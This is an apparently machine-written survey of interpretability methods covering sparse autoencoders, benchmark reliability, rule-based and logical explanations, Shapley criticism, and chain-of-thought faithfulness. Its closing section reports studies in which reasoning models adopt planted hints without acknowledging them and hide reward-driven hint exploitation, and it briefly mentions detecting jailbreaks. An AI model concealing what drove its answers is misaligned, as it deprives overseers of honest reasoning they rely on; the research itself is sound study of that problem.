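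The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to several concepts is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in a layer's activations. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent water as (1, 0), a hooked beak as (0, 1) and a grey back as (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron would be active for water and grey backs, and the second for hooked beaks and grey backs.

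This works only if the concepts rarely occur together. Water and a hooked beak in the same photograph would give (1, 1), which is close to (0.84, 1.12), the point for a strong grey back. In language, most concepts are absent from most sentences, so such ambiguity should be uncommon.

### From activations to latents and back

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. Its encoder turns a layer's activations x into a code z, with one number per latent, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂:

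z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The dictionary is much larger than the layer, often 16 to 64 times as large, but only a few latents should be active for any one input. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active latents, and λ sets the balance between the two.

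In the two-neuron layer, the grey-back latent could have encoder weights of 3 and 4 and a bias of −4, so that it outputs 1 for a grey back and 0 for water or a hooked beak. The decoder could also rebuild (0.6, 0.8) perfectly from 0.6 of the water latent and 0.8 of the beak latent. The penalty is 1.4λ for that code and λ for the grey-back latent alone, so training favours the single latent. The method assumes that the sparsest accurate code matches the model's own directions.

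The penalty also distorts the code slightly. With λ = 0.1, the total is lowest when the grey-back latent is 0.95 instead of 1. Later designs limit the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest latents for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that early work on small language models found latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Researchers later trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

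### Labels written by a language model

A dictionary may contain tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model label them. Korznikov and colleagues used a typical procedure:

1. Find up to 15 texts on which the latent is most active.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for a short label, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".
3. Collect 100 test texts, 50 that activate the latent to varying degrees and 50 random ones that do not.
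4. Give the label to a second copy of the language model and have it predict which texts activate the latent.

The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing scores about 0.5. In simulation, an older method, a language model predicts how active the latent is at each word, and these predictions are then correlated with the real values. In fuzzing, which takes less compute, the language model sees a text with some words marked and judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent.

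A poor label can still score highly. Suppose a latent is active only on the word "gull" and its label is "birds". The second model correctly predicts activity on all 50 gull texts and inactivity on nearly all the random texts, because few of them mention a bird. The label gets an almost perfect score, although it wrongly predicts activity on texts about swans and sparrows. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found labels of this kind too broad or too imprecise to distinguish similar latents. Labels can also omit a latent's effect on the model's output, since they are based only on the texts that activate it.

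Average scores can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out in 2025 that an average over randomly chosen latents gives little weight to a few that are active very often but hard to interpret. Suppose 99 latents score 0.9 and are each active on one word in a thousand, while one scores 0.5 and is active on half of all words. The plain average is 0.90, but weighting each latent by how often it is active gives 0.57.

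Meng and colleagues trained language models to write a label directly from a latent's decoder direction, to avoid relying on example texts. The best model's labels agreed with existing ones for about half of a broad sample of latents, while the smallest model's labels agreed for as few as 4% in a late layer. The existing labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their descriptions, and varied so much in quality that the researchers had to filter them first. Agreement with these labels does not show that a new label is correct.

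### Splitting, absorption and fragmented maps

Splitting occurs when several narrow latents replace one general latent. A small dictionary might have a single latent for gulls, while a larger one might have separate latents for gulls in flight, gulls on water and gulls on lawns, because each can reconstruct its own photographs more accurately. Each latent may be easy to interpret, but none represents gulls in general. The number of "gull" latents a researcher finds then depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

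Absorption leaves a general latent with unexpected exceptions. Suppose a model represents "bird" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the bird is a gull, so a gull gives (1, 1). Using two latents, each with a value of 1, gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single latent in the direction (0.71, 0.71) with a value of 1.41 reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training can therefore add the bird direction to the gull latent and leave the bird latent inactive on gulls. The label "birds" would still score well if few test texts mention gulls, but anyone using the latent to detect birds would miss every gull. Smith and colleagues report substantial progress on absorption with Matryoshka autoencoders, which are trained so that smaller parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activations.

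Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, found that ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on images also often divide one region, such as a lawn, among several latents, so the map of any one latent has holes. Neighbouring patches of an image usually show the same thing, but the training formula scores each of a vision transformer's patches separately. Shuffling the patches would not change the total, so their arrangement does not favour a latent that covers the whole lawn over one that covers scattered pieces of it.

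Spatial-SAE predicts part of each patch's code from neighbouring patches and encodes the remaining local detail separately. On synthetic data with known directions, it recovered them better than an ordinary autoencoder in 96% of comparisons. It was also tested on DINOv2, a vision transformer, using photographs with labelled regions. For each labelled class, the latent that detected it best was compared with a linear probe trained on the labels. With TopK, the latents' detection score rose from 57.5% of the probe's to 65.4%. The maps also received better quality ratings, though from a language model, but the reconstructions became less accurate, mostly in fine detail.

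Mencattini and colleagues argue that worse reconstruction can be acceptable, because the dictionary that reconstructs best may mix unrelated concepts in one latent. This matters because researchers have often used reconstruction to choose between designs.

### Trained and random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the kind of check that Adebayo and colleagues had used on heat maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared five versions of each model:

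- the ordinary trained model;
- the model before any training;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- a model with random weights except for the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input and output;
- a control that received a new random embedding every time a word occurred, so the same word never looked the same twice.

Heap and colleagues labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and randomised scores differed more in smaller models. Earlier work had found that description scores separated trained from random single-layer models, but these results suggest that this does not carry over to larger models.

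This is probably because a random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations. A latent can then respond to one word, which makes its label easy to write and its activations easy to predict. A label such as "the word 'gull'" may be accurate without describing anything the model learned in training.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In randomised models, it was usually concentrated on one word or a few. In trained models, it was more spread out in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. The description scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues stress that their results do not show that autoencoders fail to find learned concepts in trained models. An earlier study of chess found considerably more meaningful structure in a trained network than in a random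 one.

### Recovering known directions

Korznikov and colleagues first tested whether accurate reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the right directions. They made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding up about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so their settings matched the data. The researchers measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

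When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, a few directions were common and most were rare. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. A concept that matters for safety may be rare, so missing the rare directions is more worrying than the percentages alone suggest. The artificial directions occurred independently of one another, unlike those in real networks. Korznikov and colleagues think more realistic data would make the task harder.

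### Autoencoders with partly random latents

No one knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in one version and the encoder weights in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. If the usual tests detect learned concepts, the restricted versions should do much worse on them.

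The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. Besides reconstruction and labels, they tested probing and editing. The probing test measures how well the best single latent for a concept, such as positive sentiment, classifies texts. The editing test replaces some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about the city, such as its language.

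| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The fully frozen versions did worse on some tests. Their explained variance and most of their editing scores were about 0.6. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had labels that scored above 0.7. Probing barely distinguished the versions. Among tens of thousands of latents, one is likely to correlate with almost any concept by chance.

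The close match in the table is weaker evidence than the phrase "random baselines" implies, because the soft-frozen version had an ordinary trained encoder and its decoder could still learn a good deal. A decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can also have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a meaningful direction perpendicular to that vector. The results still show that these tests hardly penalise an autoencoder for staying close to random directions. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and recommend requiring new designs to clearly outperform the restricted versions.

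### Which benchmark scores are reliable

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing sparse autoencoders. He repeated each test with different random seeds, tracked scores during training and, where possible, compared them with the true quality of autoencoders trained on synthetic data. Two of the tests failed badly:

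- Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained only on male doctors. It removes the latents most associated with the irrelevant property and measures how much the bias falls.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents that matter most to one class, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for other classes are unaffected.

When these tests removed 500 latents, the scores fell as training progressed, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. On the synthetic data, Spurious Correlation Removal at its standard setting ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true directions, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Scores from Targeted Probe Perturbation at its standard setting had almost no correlation with how well the latents matched the true directions.

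Probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for directions that the dictionary had room to represent. The most reliable test was sae-probes, a version of probing with 113 datasets instead of 5 and more carefully tuned classifiers. When Chanin repeated it on the same autoencoder, the score varied by only about 0.2%, but the test still did not reliably distinguish slightly different versions of one design. On several other tests, the highest-scoring of four such versions was different in each of three training runs.

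Chanin could not compare label or editing scores with known directions, because both tests need a real language model or real text. He found that two label scores from single runs had to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. If the noise was similar in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the trained autoencoder's lead of 0.03 on labels was reliable but small.

Chanin also cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds shared only about 30% of their latents. This makes it hard to treat any one autoencoder's latents as the list of concepts a model uses, even if most of their labels are accurate.

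### What sparse autoencoders are useful for

Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests to a chat model. They added jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards, and tested the detectors on jailbreaks they had not been trained on. Some requests were innocent despite containing harmful text, such as those asking for synonyms for its key words. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on material it had not been trained on.

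No single latent could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed a concept the model uses or the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

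The comparison favours the linear probe because it tests a known concept with labelled examples, which a probe needs, whereas an autoencoder can also suggest something nobody thought to look for. In the same project, the researchers used latents to find that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and removed these differences before training the final probes. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could detect spurious correlations and poor data about as well.

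In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, partly because other groups had also reported negative results. They still expected the method to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of autoencoders that Meng and colleagues used in their experiments.

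Anthropic continues to develop sparse autoencoders alongside newer methods. In June, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a version that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation. In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) had introduced a method that replaces the dictionary of latents with text. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description. This removes the separate step of labelling latents and allows descriptions that no fixed dictionary contains. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, but the descriptions sometimes include false details.

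Other researchers have returned to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in one type of layer can be used to describe a language model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder latents can. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced in *The Residual Stream* that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations. Neurons may still be polysemantic, but they are part of the model, so studying them avoids the reconstruction error that an autoencoder introduces.

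## Rules, decision trees and logical explanations

A rule such as "if the photograph has water and a hooked beak, the decision is gull" shows how features combine to produce a decision, which a list of scores or latents does not. A decision tree arranges such rules as a series of questions, and each path from the first question to a decision is one rule.

Researchers use rules to explain models in three ways. They fit rules that imitate an opaque model, derive rules from the model's computation, or train a model that consists of rules. The resulting rules can look identical but have very different guarantees.

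### Trees that imitate a model

A surrogate is a simple model trained to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN (1996) builds a surrogate decision tree for a neural network. It labels the training inputs with the network's outputs instead of the correct answers, then chooses the questions that best separate those outputs. Fewer examples remain at each step down the tree, so TREPAN also generates new inputs that match the answers to the earlier questions and uses the network to label them.

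Developers usually judge a surrogate by how often it gives the same decision as the model. Suppose a collection has 100 photographs, 90 taken at sea and 10 on land, and half of each group show a hooked beak. The gull model classifies only the 45 photographs of hooked beaks at sea as gulls. A surrogate with the single question "Is the beak hooked?" classifies all 50 photographs of hooked beaks as gulls, so it agrees with the model on 95% of the collection even though it omits the model's reliance on water. The five photographs that would reveal this reliance are the ones on which they disagree, the hooked beaks on land.

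Adding a question about water would raise the agreement to 100%. For a real network, higher agreement usually requires a larger tree, which is harder to read. High agreement can also be nearly meaningless. If a bank's model rejects 95% of applicants, a tree that rejects everyone agrees with it 95% of the time. Even perfect agreement on the test inputs doesn't prove that the tree and the model reach decisions the same way.

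### Anchors

A rule that covers only inputs similar to one example can be much shorter than a tree for the whole model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had created LIME, introduced a method for finding such rules in 2018. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets and that nearly always lead to the same decision. Two numbers describe it:

- **Precision** is the share of inputs meeting the conditions that receive the same decision as the original.
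- **Coverage** is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions.

The program adds conditions one at a time, estimates each rule's precision by running the model on altered inputs, and looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision passes a threshold. In the collection above, the candidates for a gull at sea include these:

| Rule for "gull" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
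| Water | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hooked beak | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Water and hooked beak | 1 | 0.45 |

The anchor is "water and hooked beak" at a precision threshold of 0.95 and "hooked beak" at 0.9. The shorter rule has higher coverage, but it hides the shortcut because it leaves out water. If 96% of the photographs came from the sea, "hooked beak" would also meet the 0.95 threshold, and the shortcut would be hidden there too. Precision therefore depends on the collection of photographs as well as the model, and a rule with 90% precision can be wrong every time on one kind of input, as "hooked beak" is for birds on land.

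### Sufficient reasons

Logical explanations replace "nearly always" with "always". A sufficient reason is a set of input values that guarantees the model's decision whatever the other inputs are, and from which no value can be removed without losing the guarantee. In symbols, a set S of input features is sufficient for the decision on input v if

for every possible input x: if x matches v on S, then decision(x) = decision(v).

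Researchers also call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation. For the gull photograph (1,1,1), the only one is {water, hooked beak}. Fixing these two values guarantees the decision "gull" with or without a grey back, and neither value is enough alone.

A decision about a photograph can have several sufficient reasons. If the photograph shows a bird on land without a hooked beak, the absence of water guarantees "not gull", and so does the absence of a hooked beak. Changing the decision would require adding both. Every sufficient reason includes at least one feature from each counterfactual, meaning each minimal set of changes that could flip the decision. A program that has found all the sufficient reasons can therefore work out all the counterfactuals, and vice versa.

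To find a sufficient reason, a program translates the model into logical constraints and passes them to a solver, which either finds values that satisfy a set of constraints or proves that none exist. The program starts with every input value fixed and tries to free them one at a time:

1. Free the grey back. Is there an input with water and a hooked beak that is not classified as a gull? The solver proves there is none, so the back stays free.
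2. Free the beak as well. Is there an input with water that is not classified as a gull? The solver finds (1,0,0), so the program fixes the beak again.
3. Free the water instead. Is there an input with a hooked beak that is not classified as a gull? The solver finds (0,1,0), so the water stays fixed.

The result is {water, hooked beak}. If there are several sufficient reasons, which one the program finds depends on the order in which it frees the inputs. The reason it finds may not be the shortest, and finding the shortest can take far more computation.

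### Which models solvers can handle

The cost depends mainly on the type of model. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a conference talk given in July, summarised the progress on finding one explanation:

| Type of model | Worst-case difficulty | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers | Manageable | Fast |
| Random forests, boosted trees, decision lists | Hard | Usually fast |
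| Neural networks | Hard | Some progress since 2022 |
| Bayesian networks | Hard | Impractical |

The networks in published tests are small. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) timed VeriX, a leading program for this task, on a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. The inputs were images of handwritten digits, resized to between 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 pixels. VeriX needs one solver query per pixel, or 2,500 for the largest images, and the researchers chose a small network so that fewer runs would time out. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports a method that handles much larger networks than earlier methods by working with simplified versions of them, but the method still depends on verification tools that the paper describes as limited for state-of-the-art models.

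Marques-Silva considers it unrealistic to check highly complex models directly. He proposes requiring the guarantee only for a sample of inputs, such as the training data. This makes the computation fast for any model, but the guarantee is much weaker. In his example, a sample has seven inputs, and the values of the second and fourth features form a sufficient reason for one of them. No other input in the sample has both values, so the rule isn't tested on any other case.

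A sample can also reintroduce the problem of the copyright tag. If half the photographs in a collection show water, a hooked beak and a grey back, and the other half show none of these, the grey back alone would count as a sufficient reason for "gull", even though the gull model's decision never depends on it.

### Score and decision

The grey back has a Shapley value of 0.1 but appears in no sufficient reason. The two results are consistent because the Shapley value divides up the score, while a sufficient reason concerns the decision, which the grey back never affects.

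If the threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.9, only (1,1,1) would pass, and the sufficient reason would become {water, hooked beak, grey back}. The Shapley values for the score would still be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Readers therefore cannot tell from even an exact attribution for a score which inputs were needed for a decision.

Explaining the decision instead of the score solves the problem for the gull model, where the back's Shapley value falls to zero, but not for every model. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) shows this with a classifier that has four yes/no inputs. The classifier outputs 1 when x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three inputs is 1. For the input (0,0,0,0), it outputs 0. The only sufficient reason is that x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all 0, since the output is then 0 whatever x₁ is. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one sufficient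 reason, so x₁ is irrelevant.

They then calculated the Shapley values exactly, treating all 16 inputs as equally likely and replacing absent features with averages. The irrelevant x₁ received 0.172, and the three relevant features received −0.120 each. x₁ therefore had the largest score in absolute terms, although it was the only feature that could not have changed the output by itself or helped to guarantee it.

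The classifier's average output is 3/16. All three inputs that produce a 1 have x₁ = 0, so fixing x₁ at 0 doubles the average to 3/8. The value of x₁ makes no difference once the other three features are known to be 0, but the Shapley value also counts the orders in which x₁ is added before them.

To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input. This happened for about 10% of all combinations of function and input. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in 1.9% of the functions and about 0.16% of the combinations. Most of these functions do not resemble trained models, so the percentages do not show how often SHAP misleads users in practice. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) therefore also analyses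 decision trees from earlier publications.

A second example comes from *Explainability is Not a Game*, the revised version of the paper, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024. A college uses a decision tree to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The tree always predicts 1 for honours students. For other students, it predicts 4 if they study arts and come from a rural home, 7 if they study arts and come from an urban home, and 0 if they don't study arts. For an honours student from an urban home who studies science, the Shapley values are 0 for being an honours student, 0.083 for the urban home and −0.5 for studying science.

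The zero comes from two effects that cancel out. Learning that a student is an honours student lowers the average prediction from 1.42 to 1, but if the student is already known to study science, it raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1. Changing the 4 and 7 to 2 and 3 raised the value for being an honours student to 0.278. This change affects predictions only for arts students who are not honours students, but it changed the explanation for an honours student in science.

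### Replies to the criticism

Marques-Silva and Huang reject the reply that the signs of the scores resolve the first example, where x₁ has a positive score and the other features have negative ones, because x₁ has no role in producing the output of 0 or changing it. They also quote earlier researchers who claimed that Shapley values reflect any effect a feature might have on a classifier's output. The honours example refutes that claim if an effect that cancels out on average still counts as an effect.

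A better defence is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees this particular decision, while a Shapley value averages over situations in which other features are unknown. The value of 0.172 is correct as an average of that kind. The examples show that a user cannot assume the feature with the highest score determined the decision, which is how many people read a SHAP chart. They do not show that the axioms are wrong or that the calculations contain errors.

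The critics have come to place the fault more narrowly. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, blame the value function that SHAP uses, which averages the model's output over the absent features, and keep the Shapley formula. Their replacement is

v(S) = 1 if fixing S guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise.

| Example | Shapley values from averages | Shapley values from guarantees |
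|---|---|---|
| Gull decision: water, beak, back | 0.375, 0.375, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Four-input classifier: x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0.172, −0.120, −0.120, −0.120 | 0, 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Student: honours, urban home, science | 0, 0.083, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |

The new values are always zero for irrelevant features, but they contain no information about the size of the score. They would be the same for the gull photograph whether its score was far above the threshold or just over it.

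Researchers outside the group have also taken the criticism seriously. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on explaining the results of database queries, suggests that other measures derived from Shapley values might repair SHAP. *The Explanation Game* (2025) reports that some researchers have instead proposed attributions that do not use Shapley values. It recommends abandoning existing SHAP tools wherever rigour is the top priority.

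Marques-Silva also compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the new values from a sample of inputs. He measured the overlap between their rankings on 11 datasets, with 1 meaning the same ranking at the top. The average ranged from 0.84 for measurements of iris flowers to zero for images of handwritten digits. This comparison alone doesn't support his conclusion that SHAP's results are very poor, because the two tools estimate different quantities. He also found that SHAP's estimates have little or no correlation with the exact values they are supposed to approximate, which is more damaging if it holds for the models people actually use.

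### Models that consist of rules

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model on every input would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. Someone refused bail or a loan cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong in their case. A short list of rules avoids this problem when the rules themselves make the prediction.

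Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A program that searches for the best short list of rules found one that predicts a new arrest within two years for three groups: people with more than three prior offences, men aged 18 to 20, and people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences. This list was about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can see that it uses age and sex, and can object to that.

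Rudin disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, because when many models fit the data about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple. The argument is strongest for tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as age or income. A photograph has no such columns, so a program has to extract concepts or prototypes before a readable rule can use them. That step can lower accuracy by several percentage points, as it did with M-CBM. A short rule list cannot replace a language model, since no one could write rules for composing text that are short enough to read.

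Being readable also doesn't guarantee that a tree gives a good explanation of each decision. Marques-Silva lists Rudin's paper among those whose core premises he considers disproved, partly because paths in a tree can contain unnecessary conditions. In one of his examples, a tree has four yes/no inputs:

- If x₁ is 1, the answer is the value of x₃.
- If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the answer is 1.
- If x₁ and x₂ are both 0, the answer is the value of x₄.

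For the input (0,0,1,1), the path gives the rule "x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₄ = 1". But x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 1 are enough to make the answer 1, whatever x₂ is. Someone who read the path might wrongly believe that x₂ mattered. This example usefully corrects Rudin's argument without refuting it, since a program can quickly remove such conditions from a tree but cannot do the same for a large neural network.

Size is a more serious limit. Each tree in a random forest is readable, but the forest contains far too many paths for anyone to read. XALIGN, which displays attributions beside rules, merges repeated conditions and shows how many rules use each range of values. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues warn that a range with a high count may still have little effect on the predictions, because the count does not reflect how many cases follow those paths. Users therefore read a summary of the rules, which can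 mislead them just as a surrogate can.

### Rules about concepts

People can understand a rule only if they understand its terms. For example, the sufficient reason for a digit classifier's output is a set of exact pixel values. The solver guarantees that this reason is correct, but a person can learn almost nothing from it about the shape the network recognised. Some researchers therefore write rules about concepts instead of input features.

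Mu and Andreas (2020) used logical formulas to describe what a single neuron detects. They extended Network Dissection, which labels each neuron with one concept. Their program builds longer descriptions by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and keeps the combinations that overlap most with the regions where the neuron is active.

Suppose a unit is active on 100,000 pixels and the label "water" covers 150,000, with 60,000 in common. The overlap is 60,000/190,000, or 0.32. If "water AND NOT blue" covers 80,000 pixels and shares 56,000 with the unit, the overlap rises to 0.45. Lee and colleagues report that such formulas fit units better than single concepts. Some improvement is to be expected, however, because a search that allows longer formulas can still return the short one. A formula can also fit a unit well even if the rest of the network doesn't use the unit in that way.

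Other methods connect concepts to the model's output. Lee and colleagues describe work in which Sousa Ribeiro and Leite use probes to detect "long train" and "freight train" in a network's activations, and a rule from an existing knowledge base to combine them into "long freight train". Ferreira and colleagues instead learn the rules from the detected concepts. Both approaches rely on probes, which can detect a concept that the network does not use.

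A concept bottleneck model partly avoids that weakness, because its output has to come from its concept layer. Ciravegna and colleagues derive rules from this layer. Each rule consists of one or more alternatives, and each alternative lists concepts that must be present or absent. The rule for the gull model would have only one alternative, "water AND hooked beak". One cause of leakage is a label predictor that is too simple to combine concepts. These rules can also remove that cause, because a rule with AND can express combinations that a sum cannot.

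The Deep Concept Reasoner, which Barbiero and colleagues introduced in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023), uses a logical rule to compute each prediction. For each input, a neural network selects the concepts for the rule and sets whether each should be present or absent. The model then applies the rule to the predicted concept values. Because these values lie between 0 and 1, it uses fuzzy logic, in which the value of "A AND B" can be the smaller of A and B. If "water" is 0.9 and "hooked beak" is 0.6, the rule "water AND hooked beak" gives 0.6.

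The last step is therefore faithful by construction, but users cannot inspect the choice of rule in the same way. The network chooses the rule using concept embeddings, vectors that can hold far more than the concepts they are named after. For example, it could use the rule "hooked beak" for birds at sea and a different rule for birds on land. The displayed rule would still produce the output, but it would not show that the water determined which rule was chosen. A user could look for this by comparing the rules chosen for many similar inputs.

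The concept values in a rule can also come from the wrong evidence. For example, a bottleneck model may predict concepts about a bird's body from its head. A rule containing "yellow wing" might therefore be short, logically correct and easy to read, even though the network did not use the wing to predict that concept.

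## Explanations a language model writes about itself

A language model can explain its outputs in ordinary sentences instead of scores or rules. It may give its reasons after the answer, or write out its reasoning before the answer in a text called a chain of thought. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought.

### Why readable text need not be faithful

A language model produces an explanation the way it produces any other text, by predicting one token after another. It learned from texts that contain many sensible explanations by people. A model that classified birds with the gull formula could therefore explain its decision as a birdwatcher would, by pointing to the beak and the back, without using the formula to produce the explanation.

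Reasoning written before the answer is more plausibly faithful than an explanation written after it, because the model generates the answer with the reasoning in its context. The reasoning can therefore affect the answer, but it doesn't always. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the effect on the answers varied considerably between tasks. If corrupting the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably did not need that reasoning to reach it.

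### The hint experiment

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2023. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Models often adopted the suggested answer and justified it without mentioning the cue, which *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes as rationalising. Young's version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
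2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 30 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 12 of them, the rate is 40%.

In a 2025 study, Anthropic gave reasoning models six kinds of hint and checked whether the models mentioned the hints they used. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, and chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer. Anthropic also studied models that had learned to exploit hints during training because doing so earned rewards. These models mentioned exploiting the hints in less than 2% of cases.

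Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights, some of them released in early 2026, and collected 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size. Young classified the reasoning chains in two ways. A Claude model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Separately, a keyword search counted any mention of the hint, and a panel of three models judged the remaining chains.

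| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude judge (%) | Acknowledged, keywords first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| A leaked answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

In the second row, the keyword method counted nearly every chain as acknowledging the professor, but the Claude judge classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. Because the results depend so much on the definition, the figures can't be compared across studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's study, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader standard of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

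Young also compared the chains of thought with the final answers shown to users. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. However, the prompt asked for one option, so the answers may omit the hint because short replies leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

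### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiment fails to distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A short text has to omit most of what happens in a large network, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor may still describe steps that contributed to the answer.

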